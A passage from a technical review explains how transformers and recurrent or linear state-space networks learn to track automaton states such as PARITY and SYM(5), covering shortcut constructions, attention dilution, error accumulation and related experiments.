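For many automata, the number of layers need not grow with the length of the string. This follows from a theorem, published by Krohn and Rhodes in 1965, that automata can be broken down into a cascade of simple components. Each component reads the current symbol and the states of the components before it. Some components are memory units, which hold the last value written to them. The others only permute their states. If these permuting components all reduce to counters that wrap around, like the hours on a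 clock, the automaton is called solvable.

One transformer layer can implement either a counter or a memory unit. A counter works like the one for PARITY, and a memory unit uses attention to find the most recent position that wrote a value. The length of the cascade depends on the automaton, not the string, so Liu and colleagues get a fixed number of layers for each solvable automaton.

They illustrate the idea with a car on a circular track that can either advance one place or reverse its direction. The order of the moves matters. If the car advances, reverses and advances again, it is back where it started, but if it advances twice and then reverses, it is two places further on. One counter finds the direction at every moment by checking whether the number of reversals so far is even or odd. Each advance then becomes +1 or −1, depending on the direction, and a second counter adds these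 numbers to find the position. Two rounds of counting therefore replace a long chain of updates.

PARITY is a single counter, and EVEN PAIRS needs only memory of the first and latest symbols. SYM(5) is not solvable, because its 120 reorderings include a set of 60 that doesn't break down into counters. SYM(5) still has the logarithmic shortcut, but Liu and colleagues show that it has no shortcut with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true.

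The decomposition theorem guarantees that the components exist but doesn't give a practical way to find them. The resulting transformers can also be very wide, because their width grows exponentially with the number of states, and their counters still need more units for longer strings.

### What training finds at a fixed length

Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. Their main text gives at most a million training strings per task, while an appendix gives 600,000 to 5 million. The difference hardly matters for lookup, because there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ binary strings of length 100, and even 5 million would cover fewer than one in $10^{23}$ of them.

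For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached over 99% accuracy on new strings of the same length. These networks must have learned something that carries over to unseen strings. A typical run was often much worse than the best one, as these figures show (median in brackets):

| Task | 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 99.8% (83.0%) | 99.7% (84.9%) | 100% (99.3%) |
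| Car on a track with four positions | 98.0% (63.6%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Reorderings of five items | 11.8% (11.0%) | 51.8% (37.6%) | 99.9% (99.1%) |

The last row uses the same 120 reorderings as SYM(5), but the network must output which of the 120 has resulted, not just which of five states the automaton is in. The best run did not pass 99% until the network had 13 layers, although the composition tree needs only seven for 100 symbols. With seven layers, the best run reached 32.8%. A shortcut may therefore exist at a depth where ordinary training rarely or never produces it.

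Accuracy here is the share of positions at which the network gives the correct state, including the easy positions near the start of the string. A network could score 99% and still be wrong at the last position every time. The return in Lu and colleagues' experiment depends only on the last position, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

Training differed even more. Liu and colleagues gave the network the correct state after every symbol, so 600,000 strings supplied 60 million labels. An agent gets one verdict per episode, or 40,000 verdicts in 40,000 episodes. When they revealed the state at only some positions, the transformer's accuracy on SYM(5), the reorderings of five items, fell considerably as the labels became sparser. Its accuracy on PARITY held up, as did the LSTM's on both tasks. Sparse feedback may therefore explain part of the transformer's trouble with SYM(5), but the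 evidence for this on PARITY is weaker.

Transformers could still learn when the labels gave only part of the state. On strings of 40 symbols, the best transformer reached 99.9% accuracy with labels that showed only whether a counter modulo 4 was at zero. Such labels are closer to an accept-or-reject verdict than the full state is, although the network still received one at every position.

Liu and colleagues examined attention patterns for one task, in which a marker moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end. Some heads spread their attention evenly, as a network would to add up moves, and others focused on the last time the marker was at a wall. Earlier moves don't affect the marker's present position, so this resembles the shortcut they had designed for the task. They don't claim that the trained networks use the constructions from their proofs.

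### Where the count goes wrong

If a transformer solves PARITY by counting, it should be less accurate on counts that were rare in training, even when the string has a familiar length. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained models on strings of length 40 in which 0s and 1s were equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length with different proportions of 1s. The transformer's accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from one half, while the LSTM's remained perfect.

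Accuracy also fell as the number of 1s in the test strings moved away from the usual count. The simplest explanation is counting. The total number of 1s would make no difference to a state update, and lookup would already fail at the usual counts, because almost every test string is new. The pattern doesn't prove counting, though, since strings with few 1s are also unusual in other ways, such as containing long runs of 0s.

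The network made more errors on low counts than on high ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate counts with positions. It received a label at every position in training, so low counts mostly appeared near the start of a string, whereas in the test they could occur at the end. Training with randomly shifted position numbers, which weakens this association, made the network much more accurate on low counts.

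They also tested PARITY at lengths of up to 128 after training at length 40. The transformer's accuracy dropped sharply beyond the trained length, while the LSTM again made no errors. Some of the drop comes from position vectors that did not occur in training. Adding a random shift of up to 400 to the position numbers in training, so that training covered every test position, helped considerably but did not restore perfect accuracy. Removing the position vectors also helped but did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues got reliable results on longer strings by making the transformer write out the state after each symbol and favour recent positions, but it was then no longer using a shortcut.

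Even if a network has been trained on every position in a longer string, the number of 1s may fall outside its training range. A random string of length $n$ contains $n/2$ 1s on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$, so the count is 12.5 ± 2.5 at length 25 and 25 ± 3.5 at length 50. Training strings of up to 25 symbols never have a count above 25, but 44% of random strings of length 50 do. High counts within the training range are also rare, since only about 80 of 40,000 random strings of length 25 contain 20 or more 1s.

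Suppose the network has learned the correct answer for every count up to some limit and is right half the time above it. Its return on longer strings would then be:

| Test length | Typical count | Return if correct up to 20 | Return if correct up to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 16.5 ± 2.9 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 41 | 20.5 ± 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 25 ± 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 57 | 28.5 ± 3.8 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

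Unfamiliar counts alone should therefore cause a gradual decline, with hardly any loss over the first few extra symbols. If a transformer fails as soon as strings are one or two symbols longer than those in training, unfamiliar positions are a more likely cause.

### Which kind of memorising fits

For PARITY, the evidence best supports the view that a transformer "memorises" by learning the answer for each number of 1s. Looking up stored strings can't explain how transformers correctly judge new strings of length 100, and a limited table of counts would produce the errors seen at unusual counts. Such a table also explains how a network can do well at the trained length and poorly beyond it without having stored any individual strings.

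It is not known whether Lu and colleagues' agent worked this way. Their PARITY transformer was much smaller and learned from far less feedback, so it may not have acquired even a complete table of counts. They could check by sorting the agent's errors by the number of 1s in the string. A table of counts can't explain the agent's results on SYM(5), because order matters in that language. Liu and colleagues varied the proportion of 1s only in their PARITY tests, so those tests don't show what a transformer has learned when it only partly succeeds on a language like SYM(5).

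## Updating a state symbol by symbol, and what a fixed-size memory loses

A transformer that computes PARITY by counting needs a stored answer for every possible number of 1s, so longer strings require a larger table. A recurrent network can avoid this by learning the automaton's transition function. For PARITY, that function has only four cases, one for each combination of stored bit and new symbol, and they are the same at every position.

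### A PARITY cell with eight weights

Let $m_t$ be the stored bit, 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd". As the sum of the old bit and the new symbol $w_t$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the new bit should be 0, then 1, then 0 again. A single unit that applies a rising function to a weighted sum cannot go up and come back down. Two units can do it together, if one detects a sum of at least 1 and the other a sum of 2:

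$$f_t = \sigma(20m_{t-1} + 20w_t - 10), \quad g_t = \sigma(20m_{t-1} + 20w_t - 30), \quad m_t = f_t - g_t$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is almost 0 at −10 and almost 1 at 10. The hidden vector has two entries, $f_t$ and $g_t$, which both start at 0. On the string 10110, rounded to whole numbers, the cell computes:

| Symbol | Old bit + symbol | $f_t$ | $g_t$ | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
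| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final bit is 1, so the number of 1s is odd. Replacing $m_{t-1}$ with $f_{t-1} - g_{t-1}$ puts the cell in the standard recurrent form, with four weights in $A$, two in $B$ and two in $c$.

The same approach works for any automaton. The hidden vector has one entry for each pair of state and symbol, and an entry switches on when the automaton was in that state and has just read that symbol. The entries that are on determine the next state. SYM(5) needs ten entries.

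The PARITY cell is correct at every length because it starts with the correct bit and each step keeps it correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare this to the induction step in a mathematical proof. They say recurrent networks have an "induction bias" because they cannot reread a symbol later. This bias makes training more likely to find a reusable update but does not guarantee it.

### How errors build up

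Suppose each step stores the wrong bit with probability $e$, independently of the other steps. Later symbols do not repair the mistake, because a 0 keeps the bit and a 1 flips it, whether or not it was right. Only another mistake can put it right. If $A_n$ is the probability that the bit is correct after $n$ steps, then

$$A_n = (1-e)A_{n-1} + e(1-A_{n-1})$$

The advantage over guessing, $A_n - \tfrac12$, therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$ at every step. Starting from $A_0 = 1$, this gives

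$$A_n = \frac{1 + (1-2e)^n}{2}$$

| Error per step | Accuracy at length 25 | Length 100 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.802 | 0.566 | 0.500 |
| 0.001 | 0.976 | 0.909 | 0.568 |
| 0.0001 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.909 |

An agent with an error rate of 0.001 per symbol would earn a return of 0.976 at length 25 and seem to have learned PARITY, but at length 1,000 it would do little better than guessing. A return of 0.99 at length 1,000 would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. In some other languages, errors do less damage. If the task is to decide whether a string ends in a 1, for example, every symbol overwrites the state and erases any earlier mistake.

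In a trained network, the stored value more often drifts slightly from the exact bit than changes through random mistakes like these. The answer changes once the value is closer to the wrong bit. The cell above corrects such drift. If the stored value is 0.9 instead of 1, the next value is 0.9997 after a 0 and 0.0003 after a 1, so an error of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.0003 in one step. This works because the units are saturated. $\sigma$ is nearly flat far from zero, so a small change in its input hardly affects its output.

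In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) encouraged saturation by adding noise inside 20 tanh units during training. This pushed the active units towards −1 or 1, where the noise had little effect. The training strings had at most 100 symbols, but the networks made no errors on strings of a million symbols in either of the two languages for which the authors plotted accuracy. One of these languages requires remembering the first symbol, much like EVEN PAIRS. A standard LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on the other language, and much earlier on the first-symbol language. When the authors disturbed the hidden vectors of their own networks, the vectors returned to their usual values within a few steps.

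### Linear networks and their transition matrices

A nonlinear recurrent network has to process a training string one symbol at a time. Many newer designs avoid this with a linear update,

$$h_t = A(w_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(w_t)$$

Two such updates in a row combine into one update of the same form, so training can combine them in pairs, like the maps in the SYM(5) tree. The LRU is one of these designs, as are most state-space models, a family that includes S4 and Mamba.

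A linear update can compute PARITY with a single number. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule that leaves $h$ unchanged after a 0 and replaces it with $1-h$ after a 1. This rule multiplies $h$ by −1 when the symbol is 1, but standard Mamba allows only multipliers between 0 and 1. If a network reads a long run of 1s with a multiplier of 0.9 and adds 1 each time, its stored number goes through 1, 1.9 and 2.71 and approaches 10. It never alternates, so after enough steps rounding makes the values for odd and even counts identical.

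Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn proved this limitation for diagonal matrices, which multiply each entry of the hidden vector separately. Grazzi and colleagues extended it to any matrix whose eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches particular directions) are all real and non-negative. Their proof ignores rounding within the update. But *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) constructs a network with non-negative eigenvalues that uses this rounding to tell even from odd numbers of symbols.

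The multiplier must also depend on the symbol. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier proofs that diagonal networks with fixed multipliers, such as the LRU, fail on PARITY even if the multipliers are complex numbers. With a multiplier close to 1, the LRU could count the 1s and leave the next layer to find the remainder after dividing by 2, but it would need a longer table for longer strings, as a transformer does. This may partly explain why the LRU did worse than the LSTM on PARITY in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

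Negative multipliers cannot count modulo 3, because repeatedly multiplying by a real number can alternate between two values but cannot cycle through three. A complex multiplier can cycle through three by rotating a point 120 degrees at each step. But multiplying by numbers gives the same result in any order, and Shakerinava and colleagues prove that one diagonal layer can track a group of reversible operations only if their order does not matter. More layers can handle some order-dependent tasks. For the car on a circular track, one layer can track the direction and the next the position. No number of diagonal layers can track SYM(5).

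Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) had already shown in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 and Mamba have much the same theoretical limits as transformers. They therefore called the "state" in these models an illusion. A network can be recurrent and still be unable to track some automata.

To track SYM(5), a linear network can keep a vector of five entries with a 1 at the current state, and use a matrix for each symbol that moves the 1. These matrices have to mix entries, so they cannot be diagonal. Grazzi and colleagues build them from Householder matrices, of the form $I - \beta vv^\top$, where $v$ has length one. With $\beta = 2$ and $v = (1/\sqrt2, -1/\sqrt2)$, the matrix swaps two entries:

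$$I - 2vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In SYM(5), the symbol 0 cycles five states, which takes four swaps, and the symbol 1 cycles four states, which takes three. DeltaNet, a linear network, applies only one Householder matrix per symbol, and its standard version keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which rules out swaps. The later DeltaProduct multiplies several of these matrices per symbol, so its computation grows with the number of matrices. Grazzi and colleagues prove that networks using such products can recognise every regular language if $\beta$ can go up to 2, although their general construction may need a number of layers that grows exponentially with the number of states.

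| Update | Example | What it can track |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, same for every symbol | LRU | not PARITY |
| Diagonal, set by the symbol, from 0 to 1 | Mamba | star-free languages, such as EVEN PAIRS |
| Diagonal, set by the symbol, from −1 to 1 | Negative Mamba | also PARITY, but not counting modulo 3 |
| Diagonal, set by the symbol, complex | AUSSM | counters of any size, and with more layers some order-dependent tasks, but not SYM(5) |
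| Products of Householder matrices | DeltaProduct | every regular language |
| Nonlinear | LSTM | every regular language |

The table covers numbers of limited precision and strings of any length, and it excludes the rounding effect. Star-free languages are the regular languages that do not require counting in cycles. *Yggdrasil* (2026), which proposes another recurrent design, cites a proof that state-space models with non-negative multipliers recognise exactly these languages. According to *Complex KDA* (2026), three layers of a network that uses rotations can track any finite group, including the 120 reorderings behind SYM(5), but one layer cannot.

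### What linear networks learn in practice

Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on PARITY with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, standard Mamba's best of three runs scored 0.000 and standard DeltaNet's scored 0.017. Allowing negative eigenvalues raised both scores to 1.000.

The reorderings of five items were harder. After training at length 32, none of the networks judged any complete sequence correctly by length 30. Presenting each reordering as four tokens let DeltaNet apply four matrices to it, and a five-layer version with negative eigenvalues then remained accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 reorderings.

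Linear networks also have a problem with drift. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that a linear network that represents the states exactly cannot correct errors between them. Take a string that brings every state back to itself, such as 11 in PARITY. The network's combined update for this string has the form $h \mapsto Ah + b$. If the vectors $c$ and $c'$ represent two different states, both must come back unchanged, so

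$$A(c - c') = c - c'$$

An error that moves $c$ part of the way towards $c'$ therefore also comes back unchanged. In the one-number PARITY rule, a 0 preserves an error of 0.1 and a 1 turns it into −0.1. If every 0 also added an error of 0.01, fifty 0s in a row would move a stored value of 0 to 0.5, halfway to the wrong answer. A nonlinear update can pull the value back towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

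Chung and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and recorded the longest test length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy was at least 90%. These are the best results for networks with one recurrent layer:

| Network | PARITY | Addition modulo 6 | Reorderings of three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh network (nonlinear) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
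| Negative Mamba | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Mamba | not learned | not learned | not learned |

PARITY is a weak test of error correction because errors that change sign at every 1 can partly cancel. The other two tasks separate the networks more clearly. Negative Mamba passed at length 100 on addition modulo 6, although in theory it cannot track this task at every length. Passing at somewhat longer lengths therefore does not show that a network has learned an exact update. One linear network with two layers still passed at length 1,000 on the reorderings, so linearity does not always cause an early failure.

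In linear networks that failed on the reorderings, the hidden vectors for a single state had typically spread about as far as the distance between states by the last length the networks passed. Networks with ReLU units also reached length 1,000, so saturation is not the only remedy, but a nonlinear step that only rescaled the whole vector did not help.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports more favourable results for larger networks. Its benchmark, StateBench, asks for the values of several variables after a long series of assignments. The networks had 275 million weights, trained on 8 to 256 assignments, and were tested on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement of DeltaNet, was still perfect at 64,000 when the assignments overwrote variables or added numbers to them, even without negative eigenvalues. When the assignments swapped variables, the version with negative eigenvalues worked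 up to about ten times the training length, while the version without them failed just beyond the training length.

Networks trained mainly on ordinary text did much worse. Olmo-3-Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion weights that combines attention with this kind of recurrence, performed at chance on the swapping tasks at every length. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, handled overwriting well but fell to chance on additions and swaps once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

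### Copying and looking things up

For PARITY, a network can forget almost everything it has read. In copying, where a network reads a string and then has to write it out, every symbol matters. If two strings leave a network's memory in the same condition, it will write the same thing for both, so it can copy at most as many strings as its memory has possible contents. With $M$ possible contents and $D$ symbols, the error rate on random strings of length $L$ is therefore at least

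$$1 - \frac{M}{D^L}$$

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this limit in *Repeat After Me*, then tested whether networks could learn to copy strings well within it. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,410 bits, which 45 32-bit numbers could hold. They trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights on strings of up to 300 symbols. The transformers needed about 100 times fewer samples than the best network with a fixed-size memory. An LSTM with 40 million weights, the largest they managed to train, did not learn the task within the same number of samples. Mamba's memory was large enough, so the difference must lie largely in how easily each network learns to store and retrieve the symbols.

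The transformers also generalised to longer strings better than LSTM and Mamba when copying, the reverse of the PARITY result. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, LSTM and Mamba accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while transformer accuracy declined much more gradually. The transformers searched the original string for the last few symbols they had written and wrote the symbol that came next. If the string is "kdram" and the network has written "kdr", it looks for "dr" and writes "a". This fails if the same group of symbols appears twice and is followed by a different symbol each time, and copying did break down on strings with long planted repeats. But the rule does not depend on the length of the string, so a transformer can learn a reusable rule when the task suits attention.

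The same difference appears in language models. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text. Other retrieval tests gave more mixed results. Grazzi and colleagues list scores for a transformer and three linear networks, each with 1.3 billion weights. The transformer scored 66.6 on extracting facts from web pages, against 41.4 to 50.6 for the linear networks, but on questions about short passages it scored 31.5, against 35.2 to 42.6.

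Recall can be the main difficulty even in a state-tracking task. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained LSTMs to add up to 20 numbers modulo 5 and output every running total. The network needed only 80 training examples when it gave each total as soon as it read the corresponding number, but about 68,000 when it had to read all the numbers before giving any totals. The updates are the same in both versions, but in the second the network has to store the numbers, or their totals, until the end.

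### Remembering one thing for a long time

Lu and colleagues' two memory tasks instead require the agent to remember a small amount of information for a long time. In Passive T-Maze, the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor, walks to the far end and must turn the way the signal indicated. In Passive Visual Match, it sees a colour, spends a while collecting apples and then has to pick the square of that colour from three.

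The LRU did about as well as the transformer on the first task and better on the second. The LRU also has a fixed-size memory, so memory size cannot explain why the LSTM did so much worse than both. Lu and colleagues point to training instead. A recurrent network learns from a late reward by passing a correction back through every step in between. If each step multiplies the correction by 0.9, less than 0.003% remains after 100 steps, compared with about 90% if the multiplier is 0.999. A linear network like the LRU can start training with multipliers close to 1, which preserves more of the correction.

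A saturated unit shrinks small errors because its output hardly responds to its input. For the same reason, it passes back very little of the gradient during training. A network that can hold a state reliably over thousands of steps may therefore be difficult to train over long gaps.

### When to keep a state and when to keep the history

A state is most useful when a task has few distinct states but every symbol can affect the answer. A stored history is most useful when there are many distinct histories but each answer depends on only a few symbols. The tasks so far compare as follows:

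| Task | Distinct states | Earlier symbols needed for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY on $n$ symbols | 2 | all $n$ |
| SYM(5) on $n$ symbols | 5 | all $n$ |
| EVEN PAIRS | 5 | 2 |
| Signal in Passive T-Maze | 2 | 1 |
| Whether the $n$-th symbol from the end is a 1 | $2^n$ | 1 |
| Copying $n$ letters | $26^n$ | a few, to find the place |

EVEN PAIRS and Passive T-Maze suit both approaches, which is consistent with the transformer and the LRU both doing well on them. How much a recurrent network has to remember also depends on when the question arrives. If someone asks for a phone number before the phone book is read out, the network has to keep only that number, but if the question comes afterwards, it needs the whole book.

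Some tasks require both long chains of updates and details from far back, so neither approach is enough alone. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), language models built on linear recurrent networks can track state better than transformers, but their bounded memory limits them on tasks that depend heavily on recall.

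## Why one symbol counts for less as the input grows

A recurrent network can store a string's parity as one bit and flip it at every 1, as easily at position 1,000 as at position 10. In a transformer, information about earlier symbols reaches the final position only through weighted averages, and one symbol's share of an average tends to shrink as the string grows. Lu and colleagues based one of their two theorems about transformers on this shrinking share and the other on the fixed number of layers.

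### How attention dilutes a symbol

Suppose an attention head gives all $n$ positions equal weight, with a value of 1 for the symbol 1 and 0 for the symbol 0. Its output is the share of 1s in the string. Changing one symbol always reverses the PARITY answer, but it moves the output by only $1/n$. At length 25 that is 0.04, the difference between thirteen 1s (0.52) and twelve (0.48). At length 1,000 it is 0.001.

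A head can favour some positions over others, but only to a limited extent if its scores are bounded. When every score lies between $-A$ and $A$, no position can have a weight above

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

| Length | Equal weights | Largest possible weight with scores from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.052 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

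*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) extended this argument to any fixed number of layers. If two strings of length $n$ differ in one symbol before the last position, their vectors at first differ only at the changed position. In the first layer, every other position gives the changed position a weight of order $1/n$, so the vector at each of these other positions changes by order $1/n$.

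In the next layer, the changed position has moved by a fixed amount but again gets a weight of order $1/n$. The other positions carry most of the weight, but their vectors have moved only by order $1/n$. Both effects are therefore of order $1/n$, and so are the shifts in the attention weights themselves. The feedforward network can magnify these differences by at most a constant factor. Repeating the argument for each layer gives

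$$\lVert h_n - h_n' \rVert \le \frac{K}{n}$$

where $h_n$ and $h_n'$ are the final hidden vectors at the last position for the two strings. $K$ depends on the network's weights but not on the length.

$K$ can be very large, because it grows exponentially with the number of layers and with the range of the scores. With scores from −5 to 5, one position can receive 96% of the weight even in a string of 1,000 symbols. The lemma therefore gives little information about strings of 25 symbols.

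Hahn's result for soft attention limits a transformer's confidence, not its accuracy. The model's predictions on PARITY approach chance level as strings grow, but a probability of 0.501 for the correct answer can still classify a string correctly. Hahn proves a limit on accuracy only for hard attention, where each head reads only the highest-scoring position. With hard attention, fixing a small share of the symbols can draw so much of the attention that the output does not depend on most of the others, so the network must get some PARITY strings wrong.

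### From diluted vectors to wrong predictions

Lu and colleagues apply Hahn's lemma to an agent in their Theorem 4.6. They assume that the part of the agent that turns the final hidden vector into an output is Lipschitz, which means that for some constant $M$, moving its input by a distance $d$ moves its output by at most $Md$. The feedforward networks that usually predict returns have this property.

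The theorem also needs a condition on the language. Let $c(n,a)$ be the number of strings in the language that consist of $n$ symbols followed by the symbol $a$. For some $a$, there must be infinitely many lengths $n$ at which

$$0 < c(n,a) < |\Sigma|^n$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the size of the alphabet. In other words, knowing the last symbol isn't enough to know the answer. No transformer agent with a Lipschitz output then solves the task at every length.

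To prove this, take a length at which the condition holds. One string of that length ending in $a$ belongs to the language and another does not. We can turn the first into the second by changing one symbol at a time, keeping the last symbol fixed. Membership must change at some step, and the strings before and after that step differ only in one earlier symbol. In EVEN PAIRS, 0110 and 1110 are such a pair.

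By the lemma, the final hidden vectors for the two strings are at most $K/n$ apart, so the agent's predictions differ by at most $MK/n$. But the correct prediction for "accept" is 1 for one string and 0 for the other, so the agent cannot predict both correctly once $n$ is larger than $MK$.

The theorem does not limit a DQN agent's return. The agent collects its reward as long as the right action has the higher prediction, and choosing the action with the higher prediction is not a Lipschitz operation. If the predictions for "accept" and "reject" change from 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.501, the verdict reverses. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but argue that the theorem still shows that transformers do not reconstruct the true state accurately, which makes longer strings hard for them. That is a reasonable concern about learning.

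### A transformer that recognises PARITY

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer transformer that gives the right answer for PARITY at every length. They define PARITY as having an odd number of 1s rather than an even number, which only swaps the two answers. Their network adds a marker at position 0, so a string of five symbols has $n = 6$ positions.

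On 10110, the first layer averages over all positions to compute the fraction that hold a 1, which is 3/6. The feedforward network at each position $i$ then compares $i/6$ with 3/6 and produces a signal only at position 3, which matches the number of 1s. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. Subtracting the second head's output from the first's gives a positive number if the signal is at an odd position. The network can therefore use the position vectors to determine whether the number of 1s is odd.

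For even $n$, the size of the final number is

$$|s| = \frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With $c = 1$, it is 0.0023 for a string of 25 symbols and 0.0000015 for a string of 999. The corresponding probabilities for the right answer are 0.5006 and 0.5000004. When Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, all its verdicts were correct, though it was hardly more confident than a coin toss.

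Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can restore the model's confidence. It rescales a vector so that its entries have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that sets every entry except $s$ and $-s$ to zero. In a vector with 18 entries, normalisation then turns these two into 3 and −3 (or −3 and 3 if $s$ is negative), however small $s$ was. Because normalisation can magnify a difference without limit, it violates an assumption of Hahn's lemma.

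Real implementations, however, add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.00001, the same step turns 0.0023 into about 0.7 but 0.0000015 into only 0.0005. The constant limits the magnification, so the lemma applies again.

Chiang and Cholak then trained a transformer with the same number of layers and heads, and the same position vectors, but it did not learn PARITY in any setting they tried. To see why their solution is hard to find, they varied one weight, which scales the count of 1s and should equal 1. The error rose and fell rapidly as the weight changed. If a string contains twelve 1s, a weight of 1.083 moves the signal to position 13 and reverses the answer. If it contains five hundred, a weight of 1.002 is enough. Training can still succeed at a fixed length if it supplies the correct state after every symbol, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

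### Finding the first symbol in a long string

Dilution can also cause errors when only one symbol matters. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to recognise FIRST, the language of binary strings that begin with a 1, on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300, and tested each transformer at length 1,000. None was perfectly accurate, and the one trained at length 10 was hardly better than guessing.

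A simplified transformer shows why one symbol counts for less as the input grows. The first position has a score of $c$ and all others have a score of 0, so attention works like a vote in which the first symbol has $e^c$ votes and every other symbol has one. In an input of $n$ symbols, the first is certain to win only if $c$ exceeds $\log(n-1)$. Training on short strings provides no reason to raise $c$ beyond what those strings require.

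In random strings, the other symbols' votes mostly cancel out, so accuracy falls gradually as the input grows. If the first symbol has 15 votes and each other symbol has one, the result is correct about 99.9% of the time at length 25, 98% at length 57 and 68% at length 1,000.

Multiplying every score by $\log n$ solves this problem. The first symbol then has $n^c$ votes, and with $c = 1$ its $n$ votes always outnumber the other $n-1$. The scores are no longer bounded, so Hahn's lemma doesn't apply. With this change, the transformers Chiang and Cholak trained on FIRST became perfectly accurate at length 1,000, regardless of the length they were trained on.

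The same change helped an English–Vietnamese translation system trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens. Its score on longer sentences rose from 11.4 to 12.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The change made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths. It helps less with PARITY, because there is no single position to favour and a total weight of 1 is divided among all $n$ symbols.

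### Why sensitive languages are hard to learn

Hahn's lemma applies to both FIRST and PARITY, but transformers learn FIRST easily at a fixed length. A transformer can also compute PARITY, but training has trouble finding the weights that do so. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) addresses this mismatch by studying how the output responds to small changes in the weights.

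Average sensitivity is the number of symbols in a string that would reverse the answer if changed individually, averaged over all strings of length $n$. In PARITY, changing any symbol reverses the answer. In MAJORITY, which asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s, a single symbol matters only when the two counts are nearly equal. In SYM(5), changing a symbol affects the next state only if the automaton is in state 3 or 4, which happens about two fifths of the time. The change then affects the answer in about two fifths of those cases, so the average sensitivity is roughly $0.16n$.

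| Language | Average sensitivity at length 25 | At length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 25 | 1,000 |
| SYM(5) | 3.9 | 160 |
| MAJORITY | 4.0 | 25 |
| EVEN PAIRS | 2 | 2 |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 |

Hahn and Rofin prove that if a function's sensitivity grows faster than about $\sqrt{n \log n}$, a transformer computing it needs ever larger weights or ever stronger magnification by layer normalisation as strings get longer. Sensitivity grows faster than this for PARITY and, by the estimate above, for SYM(5), but not for MAJORITY or FIRST.

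Such a network is also brittle. Hahn and Rofin measure this by adding a small random change $\Delta$ of size $\rho$ to the weights $\theta$ and averaging the squared change in the output $T$ over strings $x$ and random changes:

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\Delta}\left[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x))^2\right]$$

For a sufficiently wide transformer with outputs of 1 and −1, they show that on long strings this quantity is at least about the average sensitivity divided by $n$, however small $\rho$ is. For PARITY that ratio is 1, half the value that replacing the answers with coin tosses would give, so even a tiny random change to the weights changes the outputs a lot once strings are long enough. For EVEN PAIRS and FIRST, the ratio approaches zero as $n$ grows.

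In their experiments, training on longer strings raised this measure for PARITY but not significantly for MAJORITY. They argue that gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, has difficulty finding such an isolated solution. Networks that fit short strings are also more likely to have learned a less sensitive function, which fails on longer strings.

### Fixed depth and two circuit classes

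Lu and colleagues use circuit complexity to explain why SYM(5) should be harder than PARITY, since dilution doesn't account for the difference. Circuit complexity classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. A Boolean circuit passes the input bits through layers of simple gates, and its depth is the number of layers. Each input length has its own circuit. In the following classes, the number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input length $n$.

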